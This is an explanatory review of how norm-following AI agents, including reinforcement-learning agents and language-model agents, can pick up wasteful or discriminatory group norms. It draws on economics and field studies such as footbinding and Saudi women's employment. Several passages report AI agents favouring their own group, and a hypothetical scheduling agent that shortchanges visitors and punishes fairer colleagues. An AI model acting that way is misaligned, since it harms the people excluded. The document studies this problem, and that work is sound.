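# When norm-following AI agents adopt harmful or unjust group norms

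## What is an agent rewarded for when it is rewarded for following norms?

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and back with approval or disapproval. Some engineers want artificial agents, meaning programs that choose actions in pursuit of an objective, to follow norms as people do. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars from rival companies, which must share the road with one another and with human drivers. One way to get such behaviour is to include a norm-compliance reward in the agent's objective, which rewards the agent for acting or sanctioning as its group does, whatever the results. Groups also maintain norms that waste effort or exclude people, and the agent is rewarded for following those too.

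Suppose a research institute runs eight software agents that allocate time on its computers. Seven of them have worked together for months, and for the same kind of job they give staff ten hours and visitors four. The eighth is new, and it earns a point for every job it helps finish and a bonus whenever it acts as the other seven do. In its first week it gives everyone ten hours. It earns no bonus, and the others push its requests to the back of the queue. A month later, though its code still contains no reference to visitors, it gives them four hours, and when another agent gives them more, it delays that agent's requests.

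In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) produced something close to the first half of this story with language models. Chen split eight agents at a time into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square, and let them divide points. With most models, agents that had watched their group favour its own members then did the same, even towards strangers identified only by a group label.

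### Norms, sanctions and expectations

The delay in the queue is a sanction, which is any act, from a frown to exclusion, that makes a behaviour more or less rewarding for the one who did it. Giving visitors four hours is compliance with the norm. Delaying a colleague who gives them more is enforcement, which means sanctioning others for breaking the norm. An agent can comply without enforcing, or enforce a rule that it breaks itself, and a designer can reward either compliance or enforcement. Internalization is following a norm for its own sake, so the agent keeps complying when it expects no sanction.

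Researchers disagree about what makes a behaviour a norm, and the definition they choose determines what the agent is rewarded for. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) uses simulations in which a behaviour becomes a norm once 90% of the population has adopted it. Vinitsky and colleagues build an agent that learns what its group punishes and has a motive to punish the same things. Suppose the seven agents at the institute give visitors four hours only because of an old default setting, and would punish nobody for changing it. A newcomer rewarded for matching the majority will also give visitors four hours, but one rewarded for matching the group's sanctions will have none to copy.

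The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes norms from habits by what people believe about one another. In her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises, people prefer to conform to a norm if they believe that others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is very common, but it does not depend on expecting others to do it. A norm can also exist when nobody can be seen following it. Starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone so that no one could expect them to share the catch. An observer who only counted behaviour would have recorded no sharing, although the norm of sharing was why they hunted alone.

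Discrimination may depend more on what people believe society says they should do than on what they personally think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur in which such beliefs were the main influence on discriminatory behaviour.

### A utility function with a norm in it

Economists have put this into a formula. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, score each action open to a person as follows, and assume that people tend to pick the action with the higher score:

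u(a) = V(π(a)) + φ · N(a)

Here a is an action, π(a) is the money it brings to the person who takes it, and V is how much that person values the money. N(a) is the action's social appropriateness, which runs from −1 to +1. It is negative for actions the group agrees one should not take and positive for actions it agrees one should take. The norm weight, φ, is how much the person gives up in other rewards to comply. A person with φ = 0 takes the most profitable action. Krupka and Weber write the norm weight as γ; the letter φ comes from a similar formula in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2015).

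To measure N, Krupka and Weber describe a situation to respondents and ask them to rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They pay respondents for matching other people's ratings, so a respondent who privately finds the norm absurd still earns more by reporting what the group thinks. The resulting number is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation. In their experiments on dividing money with a stranger, participants would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

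The formula explains the newcomer's behavior at the institute. Suppose it finishes ten jobs a day if it gives everyone ten hours, but only eight if it gives visitors the usual four, because some of their jobs run out of time. If the group rates equal treatment at −0.5 and the usual treatment at +0.5, equal treatment scores 10 − 0.5φ and the group's way scores 8 + 0.5φ, so the newcomer switches to the group's way once φ exceeds 2. The group also rates punishing. If delaying a colleague as punishment lowers the newcomer's score by one point, and the group rates the delay at +0.5 and not punishing at 0, the newcomer also starts to punish once φ exceeds 2.

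Now reverse the group's ratings. The same agent, with the same φ, treats visitors equally and delays the colleagues who do not. No term in the formula depends on whether the norm is good. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov show this with a person who divides a pie of size 2 and keeps the amount x. When the norm is to split it evenly, they write the person's utility as

U(x) = x − φ · g(|x − 1|)

where g is a cost that grows ever more steeply as x moves away from the even split. People with a very high φ give away half and people with a very low φ give nothing. If the norm were instead to keep everything, as it might be when the person has earned the right to divide the pie, then both kinds of people would keep the whole pie.

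Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's experiment gives some idea of how much people will give up to follow a rule that helps no one. Participants steered a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen, starting with €8 and losing €0.08 for every second they took. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green. There was no penalty for walking on red, and waiting at every light cost about €2, yet 62.5% of participants waited at all five. When the instructions left out the words "the rule is", 12.5% did. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that the participants may have only been trying to please the experimenter, but reply that wanting to do what an experimenter expects is itself norm-following.

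The same trait also sustains cooperation. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov sorted participants, without telling them, into groups of four by how long they had waited at the lights. Each group then played ten rounds of a game in which members pay into a common fund that benefits everyone in the group. The patient and impatient groups both began by paying in 58% of their money, but by the last round the patient groups paid in 64% and the impatient ones 29%. In unsorted groups, waiting time did not predict how much a person paid in, which suggests that the traffic lights had measured respect for rules rather than generosity. A designer who sets φ to zero to stop an agent from following bad norms would also lose this benefit.

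In these experiments the norm was mostly decent. People who were asked how to divide money with a stranger rated an even split as the most appropriate choice. An agent that followed their ratings would behave fairly, but because the group it had joined favoured fairness. Woodgate and colleagues object that this way of building ethical agents derives an "ought" from an "is". Agents that learn norms from existing behaviour without evaluating it risk passing on any injustice in it.

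### Rewards that depend on who gets what

An outcome-based fairness term is a part of the objective that depends on who ends up with what, and not on what the group approves. The best-known version comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who describe people as inequity-averse: they will give up some money to make payoffs more equal. For person i in a group of n,

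Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is the person's own payoff and both sums run over every other member j. The term with α is the discomfort of being behind, and the term with β the discomfort of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, since most people mind being behind more. With two people and β = 0.5, the richer is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the poorer. With α = 4, the poorer would burn a dollar to cost the richer $1.25.

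Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion self-centred because a person compares their own payoff with everyone else's and does not mind inequality among the others. The formula also needs a list of whom to compare with, which in the laboratory is everybody in the game. At the institute, a list of only the eight agents would leave the visitors out of the calculation.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues applied the formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Because players in a video game collect rewards at different moments, the researchers replaced each payoff with a running total in which older rewards count for less, and let every agent see everyone's total.

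McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different term, social value orientation, which comes from psychology. It expresses the split between an agent's own reward rᵢ and the average reward r̄ of the others as an angle, θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ), and charges the agent for missing a target angle θ₀:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ₀ − θ|

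The weight w sets how strongly an agent is penalized for deviating from its target. An agent with a target of 0° prefers to have all the reward itself, one with a target of 45° prefers to earn as much as the others do on average, and one with a target of 90° prefers all the reward to go to the others. Because r̄ is an average, the score doesn't depend on how the others' share is split among them. In a game where apples grow back only if players leave some on the trees, populations with a 90° target collected more in total than selfish ones (about 1,553 against 588), but a small part of the population ended up with most of it.

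Both formulas require the agent to know what everyone else receives. Vinitsky and colleagues give this as a reason to learn from sanctions instead, since companies may be unable to publish their agents' rewards and human drivers have no reward signal to publish, whereas anyone can hear a sanction such as a honk. Fairness terms also leave out part of what makes people follow norms. Bicchieri and Sontuoso point out in *Game theoretic accounts of norms* that inequity aversion cannot represent a preference that depends on beliefs about others, such as wanting to be kind to people only if one believes they will be kind too.

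Kimbrough and Vostroknutov raise the more basic objection that a model of fairness already assumes agreement about which distribution is fair, and so is a special case of norm-following. They are right that a designer who picks α, β or a target angle has to get the standard of fairness from somewhere. But that standard does not change when the agent joins a group with a different one, whereas N does.

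### Harmful norms and silly rules

The encyclopedia's entry on norms notes that many are harmful or inefficient, and those two words cover several kinds of damage.

- A wasteful norm leaves the group as a whole worse off. Corruption is an example: where everyone expects bribes, it can bring a society to the brink of collapse and still persist.
- A discriminatory norm treats people worse because of the category they belong to, as norms against women and minorities do.
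- An exploitative norm lets some members gain from burdens placed on others. In one of the games of Hughes and colleagues, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a waterway. A group that punished the same two players whenever they stopped cleaning, while the other three picked apples, would have such a norm.
- A silly rule is an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. *Reading the Room* (2026) mentions dress codes and greeting rituals.

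A single norm can be harmful in more than one way. The institute's rule about visitors is discriminatory. It is also wasteful if fewer jobs get done, and exploitative if staff use the hours that visitors lose.

The term "silly rule" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which contrasts silly rules with important ones. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes how a rule with no direct benefit can help a group indirectly, by giving members more occasions to see whether others still follow rules and punish violations. A pointless rule can also cost a group money. The traffic-light rule looks silly, but each participant who obeyed it lost €2 and no other participant gained.

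These categories all depend on how a norm affects people's welfare, and N(a) contains no information about that. A greeting and a rule against serving visitors may both have a value of +1. In that case, an agent whose only social motive is a norm-compliance reward has the same reason to follow and enforce both.

### What internalization can mean for a machine

Talcott Parsons held that people internalize their society's norms from infancy until conforming becomes a need and guilt replaces outside punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good deal of evidence against this as a general theory, including how fast people pick up new norms when their status or group changes. In Bicchieri's looser account, a norm that has served someone well becomes a default, and the person drops it only when its drawbacks clearly outweigh its benefits. For a machine, "internalizing" a norm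 can refer to three different arrangements.

A designer can build the motive into the reward. Woodgate and colleagues do this with what they call a self-directed sanction. Their agents follow maximin, the rule of preferring the outcome in which the worst-off member does best. Each agent's own ethics module gives it a bonus when its action raises the well-being of the worst-off agent and a penalty when its action lowers it, so no other agent has to punish it. They compare the bonus to happiness and the penalty to guilt. A norm-compliance reward is internal in the same sense, but the designer builds in only the readiness to comply, and the group supplies the content. An agent with this kind of reward that moved from the institute to a fairer one would not stay attached to the four-hour rule if it kept learning.

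Training can also give a model a disposition by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In constitutional AI, a model learns by criticising and revising its own answers against a written set of principles. The second method trains a model to have character traits described in other documents, such as honesty and care. Dispositions learned in these ways apply in every conversation and every group the model joins.

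Lastly, a language model may conform to whatever is in its context window, the text it can read when it answers. To study this kind of learning separately from knowledge in the weights, *Reading the Room* uses 48 norms that are unlikely to occur in any training data. One of them is to write more than 400 words. No instruction states this norm, so the model must infer it from how a community reacts.

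Chen's agents conformed to their context in this sense. Each test decision was a separate call to the model, with the earlier rounds included only as a log in the prompt. When keeping points was an option, a group label without the log produced a bias of about 2 points out of 10 towards the agent's own group. The log added between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Rewording the prompt in plain prose removed the added bias on some of the smaller models, but it persisted under every wording on the nine stronger ones. Most of the bias appeared only with the log, even though the agents met the usual test for whether people have internalized a norm, which is whether they keep complying without sanctions. The decisions were one-shot, so no other agent could retaliate. An operator who clears an agent's context may therefore remove the norm too, and loading a saved log into the next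 session may bring it back.

Ordinary behaviour does not reveal which of these arrangements is in place. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, both split points evenly between the groups when Chen let them play freely. Chen then gave each model a scripted log in which both groups favoured their own members. Sonnet gave its own side 5.7 points more than the other side, and Opus gave its own side 0.8 points more. Chen interprets Opus's result as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. Opus showed no such reluctance to favour the other side. When the script showed its group favouring the other group, Opus did the same, giving the other side 3.2 points more than its own.

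## Why do groups keep up norms that harm them?

An agent can pick up a harmful norm only from a group that has kept one. Groups can keep such norms for a long time, even when most of their members would be better off without them. Families in China, for example, bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. People may keep a norm like that because they fear punishment, because they wrongly think everyone else supports it, or because they support it themselves. The evidence points to different reasons for different norms.

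### Punishment can stabilise anything

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out to explain why people in large groups cooperate when each would do better by leaving the work to others. They showed that cooperation can be stable if members punish both those who do not cooperate and those who fail to punish. The same arrangement can stabilise any behaviour that is costly to the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

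A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Consider a group of n members with a norm that costs c to follow in each round. Following it also gives every other member an amount b, which may be zero or negative. Anyone who breaks the norm loses p to each member who punishes them. If all the others comply and punish, a member's payoff in a round is

complying: (n − 1)b − c

violating: (n − 1)b − (n − 1)p

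so complying pays when

(n − 1)p > c.

The term (n − 1)b drops out because a member receives whatever the others' compliance produces either way.

Punishing also has a cost, k. Suppose one member has broken the norm and another is deciding whether to punish. If the remaining n − 2 members punish anyone who lets a violation pass, then punishing pays when

(n − 2)p > k.

Neither condition involves the norm's benefit to the group. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of this literature, therefore treats following a norm backed by punishment as ordinary self-interest.

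Suppose a group has ten members, complying with a norm costs each member 3 and helps nobody, and each of the other nine fines a violator 1. A member who stops complying saves 3 but loses 9 in fines. If imposing a fine costs 1, a member who refuses to impose it saves 1 but loses 8 in fines. So everyone complies and is prepared to punish violators, and the group loses 30 a round. If each act of compliance also took 1 from every other member, the group would lose 120 a round, but a member who stopped complying would still save 3 and lose 9.

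Nobody in this group pays a fine, because nobody breaks the norm. A visitor would see ten people following a harmful norm without visible pressure and might conclude that they like it.

The norm is also hard to leave. Each of the ten members would gain 3 a round if it disappeared. But if seven members stop complying and fining together, the remaining three fine each of them a total of 3, which cancels what they save. Members therefore gain by leaving only if at least eight leave together. Experiments on critical mass test how large such a group has to be in practice. The norm is entrenched because no single member gains by leaving it, even though every member would prefer to be without it.

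These conditions apply to a norm that is already in place and do not explain how it arose. In a group without the norm, a lone enforcer would pay to fine nine people and get nothing in return.

### Who pays for the punishing?

Theorists have had more trouble explaining why group members punish violators than why they comply. In a cooperative group, everyone benefits when punishment deters free riders, but only the punishers bear the burden of punishing. Members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others therefore do better than punishers and should gradually replace them, after which the free riders return. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. In Boyd and Richerson's solution, members also punish non-punishers, but then someone must punish those who fail to do that, and so on.

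Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, proposed that this regress ends because people have a slight tendency to copy whatever most others do. A slight tendency is enough because each further level of punishment is needed less often. Suppose that in the ten-member group each person breaks the norm by mistake in one round out of a hundred, and forgets to punish one time in a hundred. A member then has a violator to fine in about 9 rounds out of 100, but a forgetful punisher to fine in fewer than 1 out of 100. Not fining forgetful punishers therefore saves a member so little that the tendency to copy the majority can outweigh the saving. Once members reliably punish non-punishers, it is in each member's interest to punish violators and to comply with the norm. The tendency to copy works the same way whatever the majority is doing, so this solution stabilises harmful norms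 as readily as useful ones.

In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) question whether people punish non-punishers at all. They build on another model from Boyd and Richerson's paper, in which punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, because the free riders they punish start to cooperate and the punishers share the benefits. In that model, punishers, free riders and cooperators who never punish can coexist. Krasnow and colleagues made it more realistic by letting agents punish only some of the time, move between overlapping groups and remember who had punished them. Cooperation and punishment then evolved even in fairly large groups, although nobody punished non-punishers.

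If they are right, punishment can sustain fewer kinds of norms than the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title implies. Punishers can profit from other people's compliance with cooperative norms, and with exploitative norms whose benefits go to the enforcers. Compliance with a purely wasteful norm, like the one in the ten-member group, helps nobody, so punishers cannot profit from it. Krasnow and colleagues did not allow their agents to punish cooperators, so their simulations could not have produced a group that penalises helpful behaviour.

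Real people punish more than they should according to any of these calculations. In laboratory games, they pay to punish strangers they will never meet again, even when nobody is watching and when others will share the benefits. One possible reason, according to *Punishment*, a review of research on people and other animals, is that human psychology evolved in places where encounters were rarely truly anonymous or one-off.

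The regress does not arise for an agent with a norm-compliance reward. Like the newcomer at the institute, such an agent punishes once its norm weight φ is high enough, without anyone having to threaten it. A designer who rewards enforcement therefore gives the agent the motive to punish that theorists have struggled to find in people, and that motive applies to any norm the group approves of. Researchers have simulated societies of such agents, including some with silly rules.

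### Why people internalize norms at all

People also follow norms when they expect no punishment, as most participants at Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic lights did. If ΔN is how much more appropriate the group considers complying than violating, then a member complies when

(n − 1)p + φ · ΔN > c.

In the ten-member group, a person for whom φ · ΔN is 4 would keep paying 3 a round even if the other nine stopped fining. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) similarly describes internalization as conforming to the majority even against one's own evolutionary interest. It is not obvious why evolution would leave people with this trait.

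The economist Herbert Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, argued that a readiness to accept norms benefits individuals on average. Children take over norms from their parents and others largely without checking them, and most of those norms are good for the child. Suppose a child accepts ten norms, of which nine bring a benefit of 2 each and one does a harm of 5. The child gains 13, while a child who accepts none gains nothing. Rejecting only the harmful norm would be better still, but the child would have to know which one it is, and people often cannot say why a useful custom works. A rule about preparing food may prevent poisoning even if nobody in the group knows that. A gene for accepting norms can therefore spread, and norms that harm the people who follow them "hitchhike" on the useful ones.

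Gintis had altruistic norms in mind, which disadvantage the individual but help others. The arithmetic is the same if the tenth norm helps nobody. He expected competition between groups to weed out harmful norms, since groups with them should lose out to groups with helpful ones. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, describe how such competition can work without mass killing. When a clan in the New Guinea highlands lost a war, most of its members survived and joined other clans. The losing clan no longer existed as a social unit, so its customs could disappear too.

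Competition between groups removes harmful norms slowly. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995, from records of New Guinea clans, that a custom that helps its group would take roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such competition. Competition also removes only norms that weaken a group against its rivals, so a norm that burdens a few members but leaves the group as strong as before would survive.

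Punishment offers a second explanation of why people internalize norms. Richerson and colleagues suggest that once groups punished violations, people who quickly learned the local norms and avoided punishment were more likely to survive. This would have favoured genes for emotions such as shame and for a capacity to internalize whatever the local practices were. Chudek and Henrich call the result a norm-psychology, a set of evolved abilities for inferring, remembering, following and enforcing norms. The punishment explanation, like the first, does not depend on whether a norm helps the group, because quickly learning a harmful norm protects a person from punishment just as well as quickly learning a useful one.

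Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) modeled how norm internalization evolves in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norm Internalization*. Their simulated individuals decided whether to contribute to a joint effort and whether to punish free riders. Each weighed material payoffs against the group's norms, and the weight on the norms could evolve from zero. It rose under a wide range of conditions, and most individuals ended up with an intermediate weight. A few would make extreme sacrifices regardless of their material payoffs, and norms had no effect on a few others. Internalization evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only contributing. In a later set of models, from *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, the norm also had to encourage punishment strongly enough relative to cooperation.

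The joint effort in Gavrilets and Richerson's model was useful to the group, so their result explains how the capacity to internalize norms could arise, but not how often it leads people to adopt harmful ones. A designer who rewards an agent for complying with norms is betting that most of the norms it meets will be worth following unexamined, which is also the condition that favors the gene in Gintis's model.

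### A game in which contributing destroys money

Theory had long implied that people could enforce a norm that makes their group poorer, but *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) was the first study to show them doing it. It used an altered version of a well-known game. In the usual version, each player receives some money and can pay some or all of it into a common account, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. Each player earns the most by paying in nothing, but the group earns the most if everyone pays in everything. Many experiments have shown that players pay in more when they can punish one another.

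Abbink and colleagues lowered the returns on contributions until groups of four had nothing to gain from them. In a neutral version, each unit paid in returned 0.25 to each member, so the group broke even. In a destructive version, it returned 0.20 to each member. For each unit paid in, the contributor then lost 0.80, the other three gained 0.60 between them, and the group lost 0.20 overall.

The participants, 232 students in Melbourne, played 20 rounds. In each round they received 30 units, could contribute up to 20, and then saw what the others had contributed. In half the groups they could also assign penalty points, each costing the punisher 1 unit and the target 3. Players got new random labels every round and did not learn who had punished them, which made revenge difficult.

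| Version | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (group breaks even) | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Destructive (group loses 0.20 per unit) | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Contributions began high in all groups, then dwindled in those without punishment and settled at a higher level in those with it. Of the 116 players who could punish, 72% did so at least once. Players who contributed less than their co-players received an average of 1.20 penalty points a round, compared with 0.35 for those who contributed more.

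In the destructive version, contributing three units cost a player 2.40 units, while a single penalty point took away 3. Anyone who expected one point for giving nothing therefore did better to give three, so the condition for complying held, at least for small contributions. Players also punished, even though the condition for punishing did not hold, because no one could tell who had failed to punish, let alone fine them for it.

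Some players may have hoped to profit from punishing others. In the destructive version, a player earned 0.20 from each unit that another player contributed, so a penalty point recovered its cost if it led others to contribute five more units over the remaining rounds. Abbink and colleagues accept that some players may have used the threat of penalties to extort contributions. When asked why they had punished, players most often cited fairness and raising contributions. They cited personal benefit and spite much less often, though people may flatter themselves in such answers.

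In the destructive version, the extra contributions cost each player 10.8 units over the whole game (0.20 lost on each of 2.7 extra units in each of 20 rounds), not counting the penalties or the price of imposing them. This loss is modest, since every player received 600 units in all. The experiment shows that people will enforce a wasteful norm, but it gives little evidence of how much waste they would tolerate.

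In a second experiment, Abbink and colleagues tested whether a norm existed. Another 115 people read the instructions for the destructive game and rated how appropriate each possible contribution was, using Krupka and Weber's method. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it left the group richest. Average ratings turned from negative to positive at a contribution of about five units.

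People gave such ratings even when their instructions described a game without punishment and they had not seen anyone play. The players probably brought the norm into the game from outside, since in most of life paying one's share is both fair and useful. Abbink and colleagues compare it to exchanging Christmas presents, which is generous but inefficient because people often receive things they would not have bought. Norms usually concern kinds of action, such as sharing or taking, and people apply them without working out the consequences each time.

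Punishment seems to have kept this norm from fading. About half of the raters saw the first 19 rounds of a real group's game before they rated contributions to the last round. They were less harsh on giving nothing than the other raters were, but the difference was statistically significant only for the game without punishment. Among the 30 who saw a game with punishment, those who saw more punishment were harsher on giving nothing (rank correlation of −0.67). This is weaker evidence than the contributions, because the groups that punished more may have differed in other ways too.

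Abbink and colleagues could not tell whether players followed a social norm or a personal moral commitment that they would have kept regardless of what others approved of. They suspect both, with committed players setting an example and the rest going along. If so, personal conviction introduced the wasteful norm into the game, and sanctions then kept less committed players following it.

### Enforcing a norm one does not believe in

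The punishers in Melbourne seem to have believed in the norms they enforced. People also enforce norms they privately reject, which lets a norm survive with hardly any real supporters.

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated how a group could keep up a norm that most of its members dislike. They called their paper *The Emperor's Dilemma*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story about an emperor who parades naked while his subjects admire his clothes. A few agents were true believers who firmly supported a norm, and the rest mildly disliked it. An agent complied when pressure from the agents it could see outweighed its conviction, and it also enforced the norm when the pressure was strong enough to make up for the effort of enforcing it.

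Believers in the norm were too few to have much effect when every agent could see the whole population. But when agents could see only their neighbours, a few believers could put heavy pressure on those next to them. Some neighbours gave in and began enforcing the norm too, which put pressure on agents further away. The norm could spread this way until most of the population was enforcing it, though very few of them wanted it. Ties between distant parts of the network made this less likely, because agents with these ties could see that people elsewhere were not complying.

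Pressure more easily explains why people comply with a norm than why they punish others who don't. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, proposed that people who have given in to pressure worry about looking insincere, and punish dissenters to show that their own compliance is genuine. They tested this in two experiments, one using a wine tasting and the other the evaluation of an academic text. Participants first learned what the rest of their group supposedly thought, and many went along with it. They could then evaluate the other members, one of whom had openly disagreed with the group. In both experiments, participants who had conformed under pressure publicly criticised the lone dissenter.

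A third experiment showed that this tactic works because observers take enforcement as a sign that the enforcer truly supports the norm. Each person who punishes others to hide their own doubts therefore gives everyone else a reason to hide theirs. Opinions about wine matter little to most people, and someone asked to punish a friend over a serious matter might refuse. But people usually also have more to lose by dissenting outside the laboratory, which gives them a stronger reason to pretend.

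False enforcement is a particular problem for an agent that learns norms from public sanctions, like the one built by Vinitsky and colleagues. Such an agent sees who punishes what, but it can't tell a sincere sanction from one by someone who secretly hates the norm. If it then enforces the norm itself, it increases the pressure on the people who were pretending. In the simulation by Centola and colleagues, it would be another enforcer, and it would lack the private dislike that might have held it back.

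### Mistaken beliefs about what others want

In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but each believes that the others accept it. If this is what keeps a norm in place, telling people the truth should weaken it. But the calculation for the ten-member group suggests that a norm can survive even when everyone knows the truth. Even if every member knew that all the others wanted to be rid of the norm, a member who abandoned it alone would still lose 9 to avoid losing 3.

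Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020) tested these two views against each other in *"Everybody's Doing It"*. Participants repeatedly chose between two options, and earned more when other members of their group made the same choice. Groups could settle on the better option, but the payoffs then changed so that most members would have been better off if everyone had switched. In some groups, but not all, members knew how the others' preferences had changed.

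The bad norm persisted mainly where people were uncertain about what the others wanted. Groups that knew what their members wanted were much more successful at switching to the better option, although no member could gain by switching alone. The bad norm was also more likely to survive when people earned more from matching the others. Knowing that others wanted to switch apparently made people willing to go first, because they expected the rest to follow. The result may not carry over to norms with severe sanctions, because someone who switched too early only lost a bonus for a while and did not face nine people with a duty to punish them.

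A field experiment in Saudi Arabia supports the same view on a question with much more at stake. Few women there worked outside the home, and husbands usually had the final say. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions with other men from the same area. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of the others in their session had agreed.

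The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. Every participant could choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among the informed men, 32% chose the job service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, the researchers called the participants again. About 16% of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. Six percent of the informed men said that their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1% of the others. The difference in how many wives were working outside the home was small and not statistically significant.

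A mistaken belief clearly helped keep these women at home, since a single statistic changed what some of their husbands did. Yet 68% of the informed men still took the gift card. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, or may have preferred to look for one in another way. Some men may have supported women's work in general but been less keen on it in their own family. Others may have worried about relatives or neighbours who had not been in the room, since correcting a man's belief about thirty or so other men does not correct what everybody else believes. The experiment cannot separate these reasons.

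The norm in this case is discriminatory, and the researchers did not measure the beliefs of the people it burdened most. An agent trained to match what Saudi men expected of one another would have learned a stricter norm than most of them privately held. Krupka and Weber's method would have recorded the same mistake, because it measures what people think others think.

### Footbinding and female genital cutting

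A norm may also persist because each family needs to do what other families do. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued this in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). Footbinding broke and compressed young girls' feet to keep them small. Infibulation is the most severe form of female genital cutting. Both cause pain and lasting injury, and in many places mothers who had suffered them made sure their daughters did too.

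Mackie suggested that both practices began in very unequal societies, where powerful men wanted assurance that their wives would be faithful and families competed to marry their daughters into a higher class. The practices then spread down the social scale and became a condition of a good marriage. After that, the original reason no longer mattered. A family might prefer that no girl had bound feet, but if every other family expected a bride to have them, a family that stopped would leave its daughter unable to marry. Mackie compared this to driving on one side of the road, a rule that nobody can change alone and everyone follows without police.

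In this account, parents will continue footbinding if they expect other families to keep requiring it, even if nobody threatens them and they don't believe the practice is good. Footbinding should therefore end quickly if enough families who marry among themselves agree to stop together, and this is roughly what happened. From the late nineteenth century, reformers in China founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so daughters with natural feet could find husbands. In Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, footbinding went from nearly universal in 1889 to practically absent among girls by 1919.

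The history fits Mackie's argument well but does not prove it. China's government, economy and schools were changing at the same time, and any of these changes could have turned families against footbinding. Mackie predicted that female genital cutting would end the same way, and aid organisations later organised public pledges in villages that practised it.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested that prediction in Sudan and stated their conclusion in their title, *Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm*. If families cut their daughters mainly to match other families, then nearly all families in a community should do it, or nearly none. Communities in between should be rare, because families there would have good reason to join the larger side. The researchers estimated how common cutting was among girls starting school in 45 communities in Gezira state. Families there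 put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, so the researchers could look for henna instead of relying on what parents said.

They found no such split. The share of girls who had been cut varied smoothly from low to high, with many communities in the middle. Families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who did not, and neither practice was driving out the other. This suggests that differences between families, including what parents privately believe about cutting, matter more than Mackie's account allows. A pledge by part of a village may then not change what the other families do, because they were not waiting for others to stop.

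The finding rules out the simplest version of Mackie's account, but weaker versions could still be true. A community may contain several circles of families who marry among themselves, each with its own convention, which would give the community as a whole a middling rate of cutting. Families may also feel some pressure to match their neighbours but differ in how strongly they value cutting. Those with the strongest views for or against it would then act on them whatever others did, and only the families in between would respond to their neighbours. Footbinding also ended in a different country and a different century, so the evidence from Gezira is a weak test of whether Mackie was right about China.

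## What do reinforcement-learning agents do when trained to sanction as their group does?

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have trained reinforcement-learning agents that earn a reward for punishing whatever their group punishes. The agents started out acting at random but developed norms, and on average they earned more as a result. But which norm a group developed depended partly on chance, and some groups settled on one that no member preferred. The main experiments, from 2021 and 2022, used small neural networks and are now dated, though newer studies of such agents have added to them more than replaced them.

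### An agent that punishes what its group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues described their agent, the Classifier Norm Model, in 2021 and published the work in a journal in 2023. The agents play video games in which each can fire a beam at others nearby. A hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If it is hit again soon afterwards, the target loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps. Firing at another agent counts as disapproval, and not firing when one is in range counts as approval.

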